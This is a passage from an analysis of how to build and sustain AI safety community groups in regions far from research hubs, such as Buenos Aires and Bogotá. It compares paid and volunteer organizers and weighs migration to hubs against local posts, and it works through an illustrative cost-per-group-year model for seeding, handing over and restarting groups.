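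The ratings are a rough measure because TARA was expanding in Australia at the same time, and people there may have preferred a demanding course to a monthly social. The comparison also covers only a handful of cities in two countries, so it isn't conclusive.

The two kinds of group can overlap. BAISH recruits at the university but opens its events to the whole city, so a member who graduates can keep coming. A small student group could do the same by inviting graduates to one meeting a month and giving one of them access to its records and accounts. This would cost almost nothing, and that graduate could help restart the group if a handover failed.

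### One paid organizer or several volunteers?

Organizers in Buenos Aires and Bogotá say a shortage of volunteer time limits what they can do. BAISH wanted to pay $3,000 a month for full-time work and thought it needed salaries to attract senior people. At that rate, a year's work would cost $36,000, compared with the base salary of $105,000 to $145,000 that Kairos advertised for its generalist roles.

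These accounts are useful but not impartial, because the people writing them were asking for the money. A salary also doesn't guarantee lasting support. If one paid organizer does everything and then leaves for a job in London, or the grant ends, the volunteers may have forgotten how to run the group. BAISH's 16 volunteers are slower, but the group wouldn't lose all of them if one took a job elsewhere.

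A paid regional organizer, like those Kairos plans to fund, would probably be most useful for work that volunteers do badly, such as keeping in touch with people between events, finding mentors, and checking each spring that every group has a successor. Volunteers should keep running the weekly meetings. Organizers' reports and the danger of depending on one person support this division of labour, but no one has compared regions that tried it with regions that didn't.

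### Send people to hubs or build local posts?

For someone who wants to do alignment research soon, moving to a hub is usually the better choice. Moretti's results suggest that a researcher would become somewhat more productive in a larger cluster, and the jobs are already there. If advanced AI is only a year or two away, a new research centre may not open in time to matter. The region they leave also gains something if they later advise people there.

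The main argument for local posts is that people stay where there is work. Carnegie found that 69% of leading AI researchers who took their first degree in China worked there in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. It cites China's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules as likely reasons. The figure for Europe was 60%. China's AI industry is far larger than anything a charity could build in Argentina, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

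Local posts have other advantages. Researchers who speak Portuguese or Quechua can find failures that English-speaking teams would miss, and researchers in different places may be less prone to groupthink. But local posts are hard to create. Mox, a San Francisco space for AI safety and related work, sought $450,000 for one year (Manifund, 2026). Rent is lower in most other cities, but a new centre elsewhere would still need senior staff who could easily find work in a hub.

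Governments could pay for some posts, though few in these regions have started. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found no dedicated AI safety institute in any African country. Sources disagree about Brazil. The Latin American survey found no working institute anywhere in the region, but CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Brazil among the countries that have set one up.

A middle option is for a group to send people away for a few weeks and have paid work ready when they return. Sixteen Argentinians went to an effective altruism conference in London in May 2026, and BAISH helped support part of the delegation. A trip like that lets people find mentors and choose a project, which is when meeting in person seems most useful. A part-time scholarship like AISAR's would then give them a reason to come home. There is moderately good evidence that proximity helps researchers,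 though it comes from other fields. Only a few individual cases suggest that small scholarships keep people in a region.

### What a regional budget could buy

Suppose a funder wants as many active group-years as possible, where a group-year is one group meeting for one year. The funder can seed new groups, support handovers or restart dormant groups. All the probabilities below are assumptions to show how the comparison works.

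Staff time costs $20 an hour, which is BAISH's $3,000 a month spread over 150 hours. Seeding a group takes 75 hours and restarting one takes 50, and each also needs $500 for expenses, the amount that Kairos's Pathfinder programme gives a new group. Supporting a handover takes 25 hours. Each yearly handover normally succeeds 65% of the time, so a group that is active now can expect 1/(1 − 0.65), or about 2.9, active years, counting this one and ignoring any later restart. The benefit of each attempt is:

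extra group-years = (chance of an active group with help − chance without help) × 2.9

| Use of the money | Cost per attempt | Chance without help | Chance with help | Extra group-years | Extra group-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed a new group | $2,000 | 5% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Support a handover | $500 | 65% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Restart a dormant group | $1,500 | 10% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.57 |

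Supporting handovers comes out as the best value because it is cheap, even though it makes the smallest difference to each group. This result depends on support raising the chance of a successful handover by 15 points, and there is no good evidence that it works at all. If the increase were less than about 9 points, seeding would be better value.

A region far from the hubs would also soon run out of handovers to support. Suppose it has six active groups, four dormant ones and a budget of $21,000. Supporting every handover costs $3,000 and trying to restart every dormant group costs $6,000, which leaves $12,000 for six attempts to seed new groups. This adds about 12 group-years, compared with 10.5 if the funder spends everything on seeding. Funding handovers and restarts first is therefore better, but most of the money still goes to new groups.

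New groups also need help after their first year. If the funder seeds a group and then supports every handover for as long as the group lasts, its expected active life is five years instead of 2.9. Each attempt then costs about $3,000 on average and adds about 1.9 group-years, or 0.62 group-years per $1,000, which is better value than seeding the same group and leaving it alone.

Who does the work matters more than any of these choices. At $125,000 a year, the middle of Kairos's range for generalists, the same staff time would cost about $69 an hour, and the budget would buy about a third as many group-years. Hiring in the region is much cheaper, if someone there has the experience to do the job.

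Departures to hubs reduce the value of all three options. If losing able members cuts the normal success rate of a handover from 65% to 50%, an active group can expect to last only two years instead of 2.9, and each seeded group adds 0.7 group-years instead of one. A part-time scholarship for a likely successor would cost $3,600 for six months at AISAR's rate. That looks expensive if the only aim is to make one handover succeed, because even a scholarship that guaranteed success would add just one group-year at the 50% rate, or 0.28 per $1,000. The scholarship makes more sense as payment for research, with a more stable group as a side benefit.
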